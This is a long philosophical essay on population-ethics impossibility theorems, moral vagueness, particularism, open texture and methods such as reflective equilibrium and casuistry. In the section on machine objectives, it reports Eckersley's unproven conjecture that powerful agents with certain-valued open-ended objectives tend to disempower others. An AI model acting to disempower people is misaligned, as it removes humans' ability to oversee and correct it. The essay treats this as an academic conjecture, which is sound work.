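Anyone who accepts the repugnant conclusion will give up the quality condition. In his 2011 paper, Arrhenius proved a theorem that is harder for them to avoid. He replaced the quality condition with one that rules out his "very repugnant conclusion". This is the claim that, for any population of excellent lives and any number of people in agony, it would be better to have a population made up of the people in agony and a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Utilitarians who add up welfare have to accept this too, because enough small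 positive amounts will outweigh any amount of agony.

The 2011 theorem keeps egalitarian dominance and adds four conditions, which say roughly the following:

- Adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.
- There is some number of terrible lives that it is never better to add than any number of good lives.
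- A slight gain for one person does not outweigh a large loss for sufficiently many others.
- It is worth making one person slightly worse off if this brings enough people who were below her up to her new level.

Arrhenius proved that no ranking can meet all five conditions, even one that leaves some pairs unranked. Leaving pairs unranked therefore helps only if we no longer require at least one of the conditions.

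These conditions are hard to reject, but not everyone accepts them. Simon Knutsson, who thinks population ethics is less paradoxical than its reputation suggests, objects that Arrhenius expects a satisfactory theory to let some people's happiness make up for other people's suffering. The condition about slight gains seems to require this. If the one person is in agony, it lets us refuse her a little relief so that many people who are already well off can gain much more. Someone who finds this outrageous will not regard the theorem as a paradox.

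The proof also assumes that a finite number of slight steps can lead from an excellent life to a barely good one. A theorist who denies this can meet all the conditions by ranking excellent lives above any number of barely good ones. But our actions usually change only the probability that people will have one kind of life or another, and probabilities can change by as little as we like, so a similar conflict may return.

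*A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* uses the 2011 theorem to argue for the much more radical conclusion that nothing can be better than anything else. It treats the five conditions as conceptual truths about "better", like the truth that bachelors are unmarried. If those truths contradict each other, nothing can be better than anything else, just as nothing can be a round square. But the theorem proves only that at least one condition is false. Someone who has thought hard about the proof can give up the condition about slight gains and still seem to understand the word "better", which suggests that the condition was a strong conviction and not part of the word's meaning.

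### Should a machine have one exact objective?

Peter Eckersley, who worked on technology policy, used these theorems to argue that a machine making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as allocating medical care, should not have an objective function that ranks every pair of outcomes. He thought the same about rigidly rule-based bureaucracies. Having the machine learn its objective from people's choices would not help, because a learned objective that ranks everything must still violate one of the conditions.

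Eckersley preferred objectives that contain some uncertainty, and he proved how much they need. One option is to leave some comparisons open. Suppose we leave open only one comparison in the four-condition theorem, whether the enlarged population is worse than the original. The other three conditions still imply that it is worse, so the comparison isn't open, and dominance addition is false. We therefore have to leave at least two of the conditions open.

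The other option is for the machine to assign a probability to each possible ranking. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition must add up to at least 1. At least one condition must therefore have a 25% or greater chance of being violated. For a cycle of *n* conditions, that minimum is 1/*n*.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that an exact objective must be mistaken. Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion can give a machine a complete ranking without contradicting herself. Eckersley replied that it would be irresponsible to build in any of the disputed answers while people are so uncertain and divided about them. This is a good reason for caution, but it depends more on the disagreement than on the theorems, since people might be just as divided over a consistent set of principles. He also conjectured,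 without proof, that powerful agents whose open-ended objectives contain no uncertainty will nearly always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will not unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives.

### Moral indefinability

The AI researcher Richard Ngo expects conflicts like these to be permanent. He uses the term "moral indefinability" for the idea that no ethical theory gives acceptable answers to every dilemma while also being as simple, precise and free from arbitrary choices as we would like. We may therefore have to accept a theory that falls short in one of three ways:

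- It is *incomplete*: on some important moral question, it endorses neither a claim nor its denial.
- It is *vague*: it endorses an imprecise claim but rejects every way of making the claim precise.
- It is *contradictory*: it endorses both a claim and its denial.

Ngo suspects that his own view of welfare is vague. He wants the satisfaction of people's preferences to count for something, but he thinks any exact rule about which preferences count will have consequences he can't accept. He admits that a theorist can always remove a contradiction by adding exceptions, for example by switching to different principles when more than a certain number of lives are at stake. The theory would then be consistent, but the number would be arbitrary.

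His main reason is evolutionary. Morality helped our ancestors to cooperate, and it did this by giving them strong reactions to certain kinds of situation, not by giving them a general procedure. Those reactions came from many different selection pressures, some of which pulled in opposite directions. We should therefore not expect principles that we build from them to give consistent answers about situations our ancestors never faced, such as a choice between populations of billions. (He also points to the open texture of words like "alive".)

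This argument seems to prove too much, because our sense of number and our expectations about moving objects also evolved for everyday purposes, yet people have developed exact arithmetic and physics. The difference may be that experiments can show an intuition about motion is wrong, while it is much less clear what could show an intuition about populations is wrong. Ngo thinks the underlying disagreement is about whether moral claims are more like facts or more like tastes. Few people expect a simple and exact theory of which foods they enjoy.

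Several commenters agreed with Ngo about the problem but not about what to do. One pointed out that our standards for theories are also intuitions and can change just as our judgements about cases can, so it is an open question which should give way. The same commenter added that some people can devote themselves fully to helping others partly because their goal seems simple and not arbitrary. Ngo replied that the intuition that suffering is bad motivates people just as strongly, and asked which they would keep if they had to choose. Another commenter argued that somebody may have to make arbitrary choices anyway, because a sufficiently powerful agent will run into the hard cases and have to do something about them.

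Moral indefinability goes further than the claim that morality is hard to define, because Ngo predicts that attempts to define it will fail however long people work on the problem. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether that prediction is right. Arrhenius's theorems rule out some combinations of principles, but they don't show that we could never accept giving up one of them.

### McDowell and Dancy against codification

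Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for principles that settle every case. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) rejects the idea that a good person knows a universal principle, notices a fact about her situation, and deduces what to do. He argues that however subtle a set of rules she wrote to capture her moral outlook, there would always be cases where applying them mechanically struck her as wrong. In his view, this would not have to mean that she had changed her mind, because no formula could have captured her outlook to begin with.

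In McDowell's example, a kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that someone has a right, even if respecting it will upset somebody else. To be reliably kind in the right way, she also has to be sensitive to rights, and in the end to everything else that can matter morally. McDowell concludes that virtue is a single trained ability to see what a situation requires. He uses Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following to challenge the assumption that acting consistently must mean following a formula.

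He thinks it should be obvious to "an unprejudiced eye" that morality cannot be codified, and he gives little direct argument for this. The comparison with perception doesn't show it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that a person can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical even if grammar consists of rules.

Moral particularists deny that moral thinking depends on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes principles, on the strongest defensible version of this view, as at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need. Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of particularism, argues that the same fact can be a reason for an act in one case and a reason against it in another. The fact that a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it, but at a funeral it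 may be a reason to keep quiet. Having borrowed something is usually a reason to return it, but *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* describes his example of a borrower who learns that the lender had stolen the item. It would then be wrong to return it to the lender.

Dancy's examples refute simple principles such as "always return what you borrow", but not more careful ones such as "return things to their rightful owners", which gives the right answer about the stolen goods. Kant's theory is a standard example of a principled one, yet he arguably held that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only when it is consistent with the moral law, so the same fact can count in one case and not in another. Dancy replies that if reasons that vary in this way did fit some set of principles, it would be a "cosmic accident". But if goodness simply is pleasure that isn't malicious, it is no accident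 that malicious pleasure isn't good.

The particularist can answer that the list of conditions will never end. Exceptions to principles often have exceptions themselves, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* treats this as part of the main motivation for particularism.

### Must there be a pattern?

Michael Smith, who defined rightness by what fully rational people would want, wrote *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) with Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit as a reply to the particularists. The paper begins with an example of an exception to an exception. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. We then learn that she had to break it to save a life, and decide she was right. Later we learn that many more people died because she broke it, and we return to our original view.

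According to Jackson, Pettit and Smith, changes like these must follow a pattern. People learn the word "wrong" from a finite number of examples and then apply it to new acts, and they often agree about them. If wrong acts had nothing in common that a learner could pick up, the examples would not help her judge the next case.

Some arithmetic shows how strong this argument is. Suppose that only 20 yes-or-no facts about an act could affect whether it is wrong, such as whether it breaks a promise or causes a death. Those facts can combine in 1,048,576 ways. If the verdicts followed no pattern, a person who had learned the verdicts on 10,000 combinations could only guess about the others, and people clearly do much better than guessing.

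Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, offers a limited defence of the particularists, who can say that wrong acts share no natural feature and may have only their wrongness in common. But a child who learns to recognise wrongness must do so from ordinary facts, such as who hit whom and who was crying. So something in her brain must take her from these facts to a verdict, and this already seems to be the kind of pattern that Jackson, Pettit and Smith need.

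The pattern need not be short. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make the stronger claim that a person of practical wisdom has absorbed a "finite and manageable" set of principles that together codify all of morality. *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014) disputes this, arguing that we may be able to explain how someone knows that a particular act is right without supposing that they have such a set. Other critics say that McKeever and Ridge overestimate practical wisdom, which might fail in completely new circumstances.

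A brain is finite, so any pattern it uses must have a finite description, but that description could be billions of words long. Dancy has suggested that neural networks might help to explain how people can classify cases without principles. But a trained network is a fixed set of numbers with a fixed procedure for turning the description of a case into a verdict. That is an exact pattern, although it may be impossible to state in a form that a person could learn and apply. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could therefore be right that there is a pattern, even if McDowell is also right that no one can write it down as a usable set of rules.

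A complete description of the pattern in someone's judgements might not give us a consistent moral theory either. Many people who consider Parfit's populations agree that A+ is no worse than A and that B is better than A+, but deny that a million barely good lives could be better than 1,000 excellent ones. These judgements conflict, and an exact description of how these people judge would reproduce the conflict.

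## What makes moral words vague?

Moral judgements can also be unclear without any conflict between principles. Many people think it wrong to kill one innocent person to save five others, and most of them would allow the killing if it saved a billion. Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, observes that killing one person to save 1,000 seems to fall somewhere in between. If we raise the number saved from five to a billion, one person at a time, the verdict has to change, but nobody can say at which number.

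Not everyone thinks the verdict changes along the series. A strict utilitarian allows the killing from the start, and a believer in absolute rights never allows it. Both have an exact rule for the whole series, but each gives a verdict at one end that most people reject. Deontologists who forbid the killing to save five people but allow it to save a billion need a threshold. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, mentions a complaint by Anthony Ellis and Larry Alexander that any such threshold would be unacceptably arbitrary. It is hard to see why the threshold should be 1,000 and not 1,001.

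### The sorites paradox

The series gives rise to a very old kind of puzzle, the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap:

1. It is wrong to kill one person to save 5.
2. For any number *N*, if it is wrong to kill one person to save *N* people, it is wrong to kill one person to save *N* + 1.
3. So it is wrong to kill one person to save a billion.

The conclusion follows after 999,999,995 uses of the second premise. That premise seems plausible because one extra life among a thousand hardly seems enough to make a wrong act permissible. But we can also run the argument backwards. If it is permissible to kill one person to save a billion, it seems just as permissible to kill one to save a billion minus one, and so on down to five. The same small steps therefore lead us to conclude both that every killing in the series is wrong and that every one is permissible. If we reject the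 second premise, ordinary logic commits us to a number at which the killing is wrong but would be permissible if it saved one more person, and few people believe there is such a number.

With most moral words, a series of small steps can lead from a plausible judgement to an implausible one. Constantinescu's *Moral Vagueness* gives the example of a person who ought to give £10 a month to charity. If she ought to give £10, she ought to give £10.01, and repeating this step leads to the conclusion that she ought to give everything she has. A Kantian might say that "honest" has a sharp boundary at the first lie, but "cruel" does not seem to have one. An injection that causes a barely perceptible pinprick isn't cruel, and neither is one that hurts very slightly more, yet after enough of these increases the patient is in agony.

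People may also be unsure about killing one to save 1,000 because they don't know which moral theory is true, or how much weight to give to a right. Wen calls this moral uncertainty and sets it aside. But a deontologist who was certain of her theory and knew everything about the people involved could still be unable to say where the threshold is. Open texture doesn't explain her difficulty either, because the number 1,000 isn't unforeseen.

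### Where is the cutoff?

On the *epistemic* theory, the second premise is false and there is a sharp cutoff. Perhaps it is wrong to kill one person to save 8,412 people and permissible to do so to save 8,413. Timothy Williamson, the theory's best-known defender, argues that nobody can know where such a cutoff lies. The boundary of a word like "bald" depends on how people use it, and slightly different usage would have moved the boundary slightly, so someone who guessed the right number would be right by luck and would not know it. If the same is true of moral words, an exact definition of "wrong" exists and contains some particular number. A philosopher could write that definition down, but neither she nor her readers could know that it was the right one and not one with a slightly different number.

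On the *semantic* theory, there is no single cutoff because speakers have never settled on one. Their usage rules out some ways of making "permissible" exact and leaves others open, and each one left open is called a *precisification*. In this series, each precisification is a number *K*, where killing one person is permissible if it saves at least *K* people and wrong if it saves fewer. Suppose usage leaves open every *K* from 100 to 100,000. A claim is then determinately true if it is true on all these precisifications, determinately false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate otherwise.

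| Claim | *K* = 100 | *K* = 5,000 | *K* = 100,000 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing one to save 5 is permissible | False | False | False | Determinately false |
| Killing one to save 1,000 is permissible | True | False | False | Indeterminate |
| Killing one to save a billion is permissible | True | True | True | Determinately true |
| One more life never makes a wrong killing permissible | False | False | False | Determinately false |

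The last claim, which is the second premise of the paradox, is false on every precisification because each has a cutoff. So it is determinately true that there is a cutoff, although no number is determinately the cutoff. Critics find this hard to accept, since we normally expect a claim that some number has a property to be true because a particular number has it. But the theory preserves the connections between cases. For example, it is determinately true that if we may kill one person to save 1,000, we may kill one to save 2,000, even though both halves of that sentence are indeterminate.

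With this range there are 99,901 exact definitions, all equally faithful to what people mean. An author who picked one would be making a decision, not reporting a discovery. Legislators make this kind of decision when they set an age limit of 18 for pornography. As Constantinescu points out, nobody thinks this makes the word "harmful" any less vague. A film that would harm a boy one second before he turns 18 would also harm him one second after.

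On the *ontic* theory, the moral facts themselves are unsettled. Schoenfield takes her test for this from the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who asks whether the vagueness would remain if we knew everything and spoke a language perfectly suited to describing the world. If it would, then the vagueness does not come from our ignorance or our words. An exact definition would in that case be inaccurate, like a map with a crisp line around a bank of fog. It would give a verdict on killing one person to save 1,000 when there was no fact for the verdict to match. (How someone ought to act in such a case is a further question.)

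### Can a moral realist blame the language?

Schoenfield argues that robust moral realists can't apply the semantic theory to "wrong", even though most philosophers accept it for words like "bald" and extending it seems natural. Robust moral realists hold that moral truths are necessary and that moral properties belong to the deep structure of the world. She argues by elimination that if they accept moral vagueness at all, they must accept the ontic theory.

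Her case against the semantic theory starts with an imagined community that speaks just as we do, except that it applies "permissible" slightly more liberally. Suppose we firmly call it wrong to kill one person to save 90, and they firmly call it permissible. If they applied "bald" slightly more liberally than we do, we would conclude that the word covered a few more people in their language than in ours. If "permissible" works the same way, its reference (the property it picks out) shifts whenever usage does.

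Schoenfield thinks that this would have an absurd result. In her example, Cheryl and her partner are agonising over whether it would be permissible to abort a fetus at 150 days. A linguistic anthropologist gives them surveys of how people in their community use the word "permissible". The couple, who are experts in the philosophy of language, work through the data and find that every precisification consistent with the usage allows the abortion. They are relieved, but surely they have not answered the question that was troubling them. Surveys would be a reasonable way to settle whether a man with thinning hair counts as bald, because that question is about little more than usage.

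A realist should therefore hold that moral words keep their reference when usage shifts slightly. The elimination depends on this claim, because without it she could treat borderline killings like borderline baldness, as linguistic indecision, and would not need unsettled facts. The Twin Earth example gives the claim some independent support, since we seem to disagree with the more liberal community rather than talk about a different property.

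The realist then has to explain what keeps a moral word's reference fixed. Some philosophers think that certain properties are so basic that words tend to refer to them even when usage doesn't fit them perfectly. Ralph Wedgwood holds that "better" refers to whatever relation makes it correct to move from judging one act better than another to preferring it. On either account, if exactly one property qualifies, the word has a sharp boundary and there is no semantic vagueness to explain. If several qualify equally, usage might determine which one the word refers to, but then reference shifts with usage after all. If nothing determines which one, Schoenfield argues, moral words would still be vague in a perfect language spoken by people who knew everything, which is ontic vagueness by Barnes's test.

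The epistemic theory runs into the same difficulty, because Williamson explains our ignorance of a word's boundaries by the way they shift with usage. A realist therefore needs another explanation of why nobody can find the cutoff. Otherwise, our ignorance of it would be like our ignorance of the number of stars, which has nothing to do with vagueness. Wylie Breckenridge and Ofra Magidor have proposed that reference can be like a lottery, in which only luck explains why a word picks out one property and not a neighbouring one. Schoenfield replies that the result of a lottery about words could hardly give anyone a reason not to kill.

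Only the ontic theory remains. She gives no positive defence of it, and many philosophers reject unsettled facts altogether. She accepts that they may instead conclude from the same argument that robust realism is false or that morality isn't vague. She also grants that somebody might devise a theory not on her list. Her argument is therefore best read as presenting realists with a choice, and it gives them a reason to accept the ontic theory only if they find unsettled facts easier to believe in than the alternatives.

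### Does usage settle anything?

The story of Cheryl is less decisive than it looks. If the abortion really is a borderline case, the surveys will presumably show that people are divided or hesitant, and the couple will still be in doubt. If the surveys show that nearly everyone agrees, the case was never borderline, and we might expect fluent speakers to have known that already. The example still has some force, because a couple might be unsure where agreement in their community ends, and it would be odd for them to settle a moral doubt by consulting surveys.

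Another gap is that a survey might show which property "permissible" picks out without showing whether a given abortion has that property. Wen takes this point from Hawthorne. In *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (2022), Hawthorne defends the epistemic theory of moral vagueness against recent objections. On his version, killing becomes permissible at exactly one place in the series, and an omniscient being would know where.

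Wen wants to keep the semantic theory and let reference shift. Usage helps determine what a moral word refers to, but speakers don't control the result, much as people contribute to global warming without controlling how far temperatures rise. Wen's model is Gareth Evans's account of the name "Madagascar", which supposedly once referred to part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island after Marco Polo misunderstood a report. Speakers associate descriptions with a word, and when enough of the important ones change, the word may come to refer to something else. In the same way, "permissible" might gradually come to cover killing one person to save 1,000.

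This makes the semantic theory coherent, but it fits poorly with robust realism. Few realists would be reassured to hear that what the word refers to changes in ways nobody controls. Wen largely concedes this and recommends a minimal realism, on which "it is a fact that genocide is wrong" means no more than "genocide is wrong". But Schoenfield's conclusion was only about robust realists, so adopting minimal realism does not refute it.

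Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, gives a reply that robust realists can use. He agrees that moral words keep their reference, but argues that they can still be semantically vague. On his account, "wrong" refers to whatever property makes it most rational to go from "that act is wrong" to blaming the person who did it. Suppose a killing has the property wrong₁ if it saves fewer than 1,000 people, and wrong₂ if it saves fewer than 1,001. Blame seems no more rational as a response to one property than to the other, so nothing settles which of them "wrong" refers to, and the word is vague. Its reference is still stable, because it is fixed by the word's connection with blame and not by people's readiness to apply the word to particular killings. The more liberal community blames people for what it calls wrong, just as we do, so its word is indeterminate among the same properties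 as ours.

Schoenfield had anticipated a view of this kind and objected that the vagueness would survive in a perfect language. Sud answers that a perfect language could have a separate word for each exact property, with distinctions far finer than those in anyone's practice of blaming, and that nothing in it would be vague. We should not imagine it as a language that people could speak. He adds that a language can be vague about the most basic things even when the things themselves are not vague. Suppose we invent two words and stipulate that one refers to electrons and the other to quarks, without specifying which is which. What each word refers to is then unsettled, even though nothing about electrons is.

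This seems to be enough to block the elimination. But it requires moral reality to contain a great many exact properties, tens of thousands for this one series. Sud admits that this may not be attractive, but he points out that any realist who accepts the semantic theory is committed to it. He suggests that the commitment would be easier to accept if all these properties depended on a few undiscovered fundamental ones, as the countless exact ways of having little hair depend on a few properties in physics. There could then be an exact moral theory even though "wrong" had no exact definition, since the theory would be stated in other terms.

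### Are moral properties themselves vague or sharp?

Non-naturalists believe that words like "permissible" refer to moral properties that are independent of people's minds and cannot be reduced to natural ones. Two non-naturalists, Russ Shafer-Landau and Derek Parfit, suggested that vagueness helps to explain why some moral disagreements never end, because people may be arguing about whether an act is wrong when the question has no answer. Constantinescu argues that non-naturalists are not entitled to this explanation. He asks whether the moral properties they believe in are vague or sharp, and finds problems with both answers.

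If permissibility is vague, something must explain why it has no sharp boundary. Speakers' conventions might explain this, but then permissibility would depend partly on people's minds. If the vagueness belongs to the property itself, Constantinescu thinks the property must cover a range of more exact properties that has no clear limits, as blue covers a range of exact shades. Being blue is then just having one of those shades. If the exact properties that make up permissibility are natural, permissibility looks reducible to natural properties. The non-naturalist can insist that the exact properties are moral too, but then she no longer explains vagueness by vague properties and must defend sharp moral properties.

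One way to have sharp properties is to accept the abundance that Sud describes. Constantinescu finds it very odd that there should be many slightly different permissibilities, none of them natural. An expressivist, for whom moral judgements express attitudes, can explain this abundance by people's ambivalence, but a non-naturalist has no such explanation. The other way is to accept a single property with a cutoff that no one could discover. According to Schoenfield, Constantinescu argues that a moral fact must be able to give a person a reason that she could recognise if her reasoning were ideal, and that an undiscoverable cutoff could not do this.

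That last step is open to challenge, because philosophers disagree about whether some obligations could be unknowable. A non-naturalist who thinks they could be can say that there is one exact number in the series and that we will never learn it. She would avoid the dilemma, but she would still have to explain why we can't know the number.

### What if moral claims express attitudes?

Expressivists are non-cognitivists, so they don't have to explain how moral facts could be unsettled. But Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, shows that doing without moral properties makes vagueness harder for them to explain. They explain the meaning of "wrong" by the attitude it expresses and not by the acts it covers, so they can't simply assume that usage leaves open which of several exact properties the word refers to. They could suppose instead that usage leaves open which exact degree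 of disapproval the word expresses, but a word like "permissible" is vague and doesn't seem to come in degrees.

Most of them also can't call borderline claims neither true nor false. As quasi-realists, they usually hold that calling a claim true adds nothing to asserting it, and calling it false adds nothing to denying it. Suppose the claim "killing one to save 1,000 is wrong" is neither true nor false. Since it is not true, killing one to save 1,000 isn't wrong. But then the claim is false, which contradicts what we supposed.

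Gamester avoids these problems by asking what it is to *think* that a moral question is indeterminate. He answers that it is to think the non-moral facts don't warrant a verdict either way, however much we learn. He uses this idea to define determinacy. A person inquires into a moral question by making what she regards as improvements to her outlook, such as learning more facts or removing inconsistencies. A verdict is stable if it would survive all further improvements. A moral claim is determinately the case if and only if it is the only stable verdict on its question that any reasonable inquirer could reach. If neither the claim nor its denial meets this condition, the question is indeterminate. This can happen because no verdict is ever stable or because inquirers can reach opposite stable verdicts.

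Anna, whose opinion about killing one person to save five depended on which of two arguments she heard first, would be an example of the latter. If her way of handling arguments counts as reasonable, it is indeterminate whether that killing is wrong, and even the start of the series is no longer a clear case. Gamester deliberately leaves open which outlooks are reasonable, and suggests that anyone who finds too much indeterminacy on his account should count fewer outlooks as reasonable. This is a fair reply, but it makes the size of the borderline area depend on a further judgement about whose thinking deserves serious attention.

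Once the determinate cases are in place, an expressivist can define a precisification as any exact boundary for "wrong" that agrees with all of those cases and respects the connections between cases. The expressivist can then use the semantic theory's rule that a sentence is true exactly when it is true on every precisification. But the boundaries no longer explain why "wrong" is vague.

### The edges of the borderline area

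The range from 100 to 100,000 was only an illustration, and nobody could supply the real one. If *K* = 100 is a permissible way to make the word exact, *K* = 99 seems permissible too. The list of permissible precisifications is therefore vague itself, which philosophers call *higher-order vagueness*. The paradox returns with "determinately wrong" in place of "wrong". It is determinately wrong to kill one person to save five, and saving one more life does not seem enough to turn a determinately wrong killing into a borderline one. Repeating this step again leads to the mistaken conclusion that it is determinately wrong to kill one person to save a billion.

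Wen leaves open whether the gap between the wrong and the permissible killings has sharp edges. A defender of the semantic theory can say that "permissible precisification" is also vague, with precisifications of its own, and repeat this at every level. This is consistent, but it means she can never give a complete and exact list of the permissible precisifications. On the epistemic theory, the edges of the borderline area are further boundaries that nobody can find.

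This limits what we gain by adding "indeterminate" to the verdicts a rightness function may return. A function with two verdicts needs one cutoff in this series that its author can't justify. Adding a third verdict means the function needs two such cutoffs, one where the killings stop being determinately wrong and another where they become determinately permissible.

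## How do people judge a case unlike any they have met?

A deontologist can see in advance that she has no exact number of lives at which killing one person becomes permissible. People notice other gaps in the meanings of their words only when something happens that nobody had imagined. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann called these gaps "open texture" in a 1945 paper. According to Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, the original German term was *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts.

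Waismann imagined going into the next room to check that there is a cat there, and seeing one. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life. People who learned the word "cat" never had such an animal in mind, so their past use of the word doesn't settle whether it was a cat. We can make "tall" exact by choosing a height, but we can't do the same for "cat". As Margalit sums up the argument in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can determine how to apply such a word in every possible situation, because we cannot envisage every possible situation.

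*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, which traces the idea to Wittgenstein's drafts and lectures, objects that Waismann's argument does not clearly separate a point about meaning from a point about knowledge. The word "cat" may have no settled application to the giant creature, or it may have one and we can't tell what it is. Someone who holds the epistemic theory of vagueness could take the second view.

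The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law in a 1958 debate with Lon Fuller in the *Harvard Law Review*. Schauer (2008) revisits the debate in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule has a core of clear applications, such as an ordinary car, and a penumbra of doubtful ones, such as roller skates or a toy car. Fuller replied with the example of a military truck in working order that some patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that the wording of a rule can never determine the outcome by itself.

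That conclusion seems too strong. A park-keeper could say that the memorial breaks the rule and that the council ought to make an exception. But Fuller's truck shows that an unforeseen case can cause trouble even when every word in the rule plainly applies to it.

### Past verdicts fit more than one rule

In 1982, Saul Kripke published a more general problem that he had found in Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant "quus". The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and otherwise it is 5.

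This is absurd, but it is hard to say what makes it wrong. All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. She may say that she was following a method, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. She may say that she was always disposed to answer 125. But people are also disposed to make mistakes, and her dispositions don't show which of her answers would be mistakes. In Kripke's own solution, we say that someone means plus if her answers agree with her community's often enough, and no further fact about her is needed.

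The same difficulty affects Yudkowsky's claim that "right" names a fixed computation, because a person's moral verdicts so far are compatible with many computations. Nobody has to invent anything as odd as quus to see this. Suppose the park-keeper has given two rulings, banning a car and allowing a bicycle. At least three sensible rules fit both:

| Rule | Car | Bicycle | Electric scooter | Horse-drawn carriage | Lorry |
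|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing with a motor | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Nothing over 100 kg | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Nothing with a number plate | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued that people could not learn the word "wrong" from examples unless wrong acts followed some pattern. The table shows how much the learner has to add to the examples, though it doesn't refute their argument. She must already know which features are worth noticing, and in ethics people often disagree about that.

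Vagueness makes the problem worse by adding more candidate rules. Suppose the keeper says he was banning heavy things. If the car weighed 1,200 kg and the bicycle 15 kg, any cutoff between those weights fits his rulings, so they don't settle whether a 90 kg cargo bicycle may come in. But a 3,000 kg lorry is over all of these cutoffs, so he can turn it away without deciding exactly what he meant by "heavy". Vagueness does no harm in a new case if all the remaining candidate rules lead to the same verdict.

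### Adjusting principles and verdicts to each other

Moral philosophers most often deal with new cases by a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a person revising both her principles and her judgements until they agree, taking account of the relevant arguments and theories. Suppose, for example, that a company offers Ruth a talking replica of her dead grandfather, built from his private diaries, and she has never had to think about anything like it.

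1. Ruth collects moral judgements that she is confident about, and that she made when she was calm, well informed and had nothing to gain. She thinks it is wrong to read a living person's diary without permission. She also thinks it was fine to publish Samuel Pepys's diary more than a century after he died.
2. She looks for a principle behind these judgements. "Never use anyone's private words without their consent" explains the first but condemns the publication of Pepys. So she tries "never do so while anybody it could hurt is still alive".
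3. She tests the new principle on other cases. A man with no family asks a friend to burn his diaries, and the friend publishes them after the funeral. The principle allows this, but Ruth thinks it is wrong. She can give up that judgement, on the ground that nothing can hurt the dead, or she can add to the principle that one must respect people's known wishes.
4. She considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and theories that bear on the matter, such as accounts of whether a person can be harmed after death.
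5. When her principles and judgements agree, she applies them to the replica. Her grandfather left no instructions, but her grandmother is alive and the idea distresses her. The principle forbids it.

If Ruth finds the last verdict absurd, she has to go back and revise something. A principle can apply to cases she hasn't judged before, but she can still reject what it implies about them.

Critics object that reflective equilibrium need not lead everyone to the same conclusions. Rawls admitted that a person's initial judgements and the course of her reflection might affect her conclusions, just as the order of the arguments decided what Anna believed about killing one person to save five. There is some evidence that this happens to real people. The encyclopedia cites a 2015 experiment in which Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers'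 judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. A defender can reply that Ruth should learn about such effects at step 4 and correct for them. But a defender could give the same reply to any criticism, which is why Joseph Raz said that reflective equilibrium was only the usual philosophical argument under another name, and not a method at all. T. M. Scanlon largely accepts the charge, but answers that the method still prevents anyone from exempting a favourite class of judgements from revision.

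In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun answer the complaint that reflective equilibrium is vague with a formal model. The model pairs a person's commitments with a theory meant to systematise them. It scores each pair by how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how systematic the theory is, and how far the commitments have moved from the person's original ones. This shows that the idea is consistent enough to formalise. Someone still has to set the weights of the three scores, and a person who gives more weight to having a systematic theory will give up more of her original judgements.

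### Going by the nearest clear case

Casuists start from paradigm cases, whose verdicts nobody disputes, instead of principles. They ask which paradigm case the new case resembles most and give it the same verdict. Priests once used this method to advise on matters of conscience, and it remains common in medical ethics and in courts that follow precedent. The replica of Ruth's grandfather is a little like an actor playing a dead king, which is permissible, and a little like forging a letter from a dead man to his widow, which is not. It is hard to say which resemblance is closer.

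The philosopher Martin Peterson proposes measuring the similarity between cases by treating them as points in a space, where the distance between two points represents how different the cases are morally. Each paradigm case has a region containing all the points nearer to it than to any other paradigm. Together, these regions form what mathematicians call a Voronoi tessellation. A new case is grouped with the paradigm whose region it falls in.

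Suppose we score cases only by how far they deceive people. The play scores 0 and the forgery 10. The replica scores 4, because the family know what it is but sometimes forget. It is 4 units from the play and 6 from the forgery, so it counts as permitted.

Now we add a second feature, how much the act depends on private material. The play scores 0 on this, and the forgery and the replica both score 6, because both draw on diaries. By Pythagoras's theorem:

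- From the replica to the play: √(4² + 6²) = √52 ≈ 7.2
- From the replica to the forgery: √(6² + 0²) = 6

The forgery is now nearer, and the verdict changes to forbidden. None of the facts about the replica have changed.

The result depends on the units as well as the features. If we score privacy on a scale half as long, the play gets 0 and the replica and the forgery each get 3. The replica's distance to the play falls to √(4² + 3²) = 5, while its distance to the forgery is still 6, so the replica is permitted again. Whoever chooses the scale is deciding how much privacy matters compared with deception, and that decision has to be made before the distances can be calculated.

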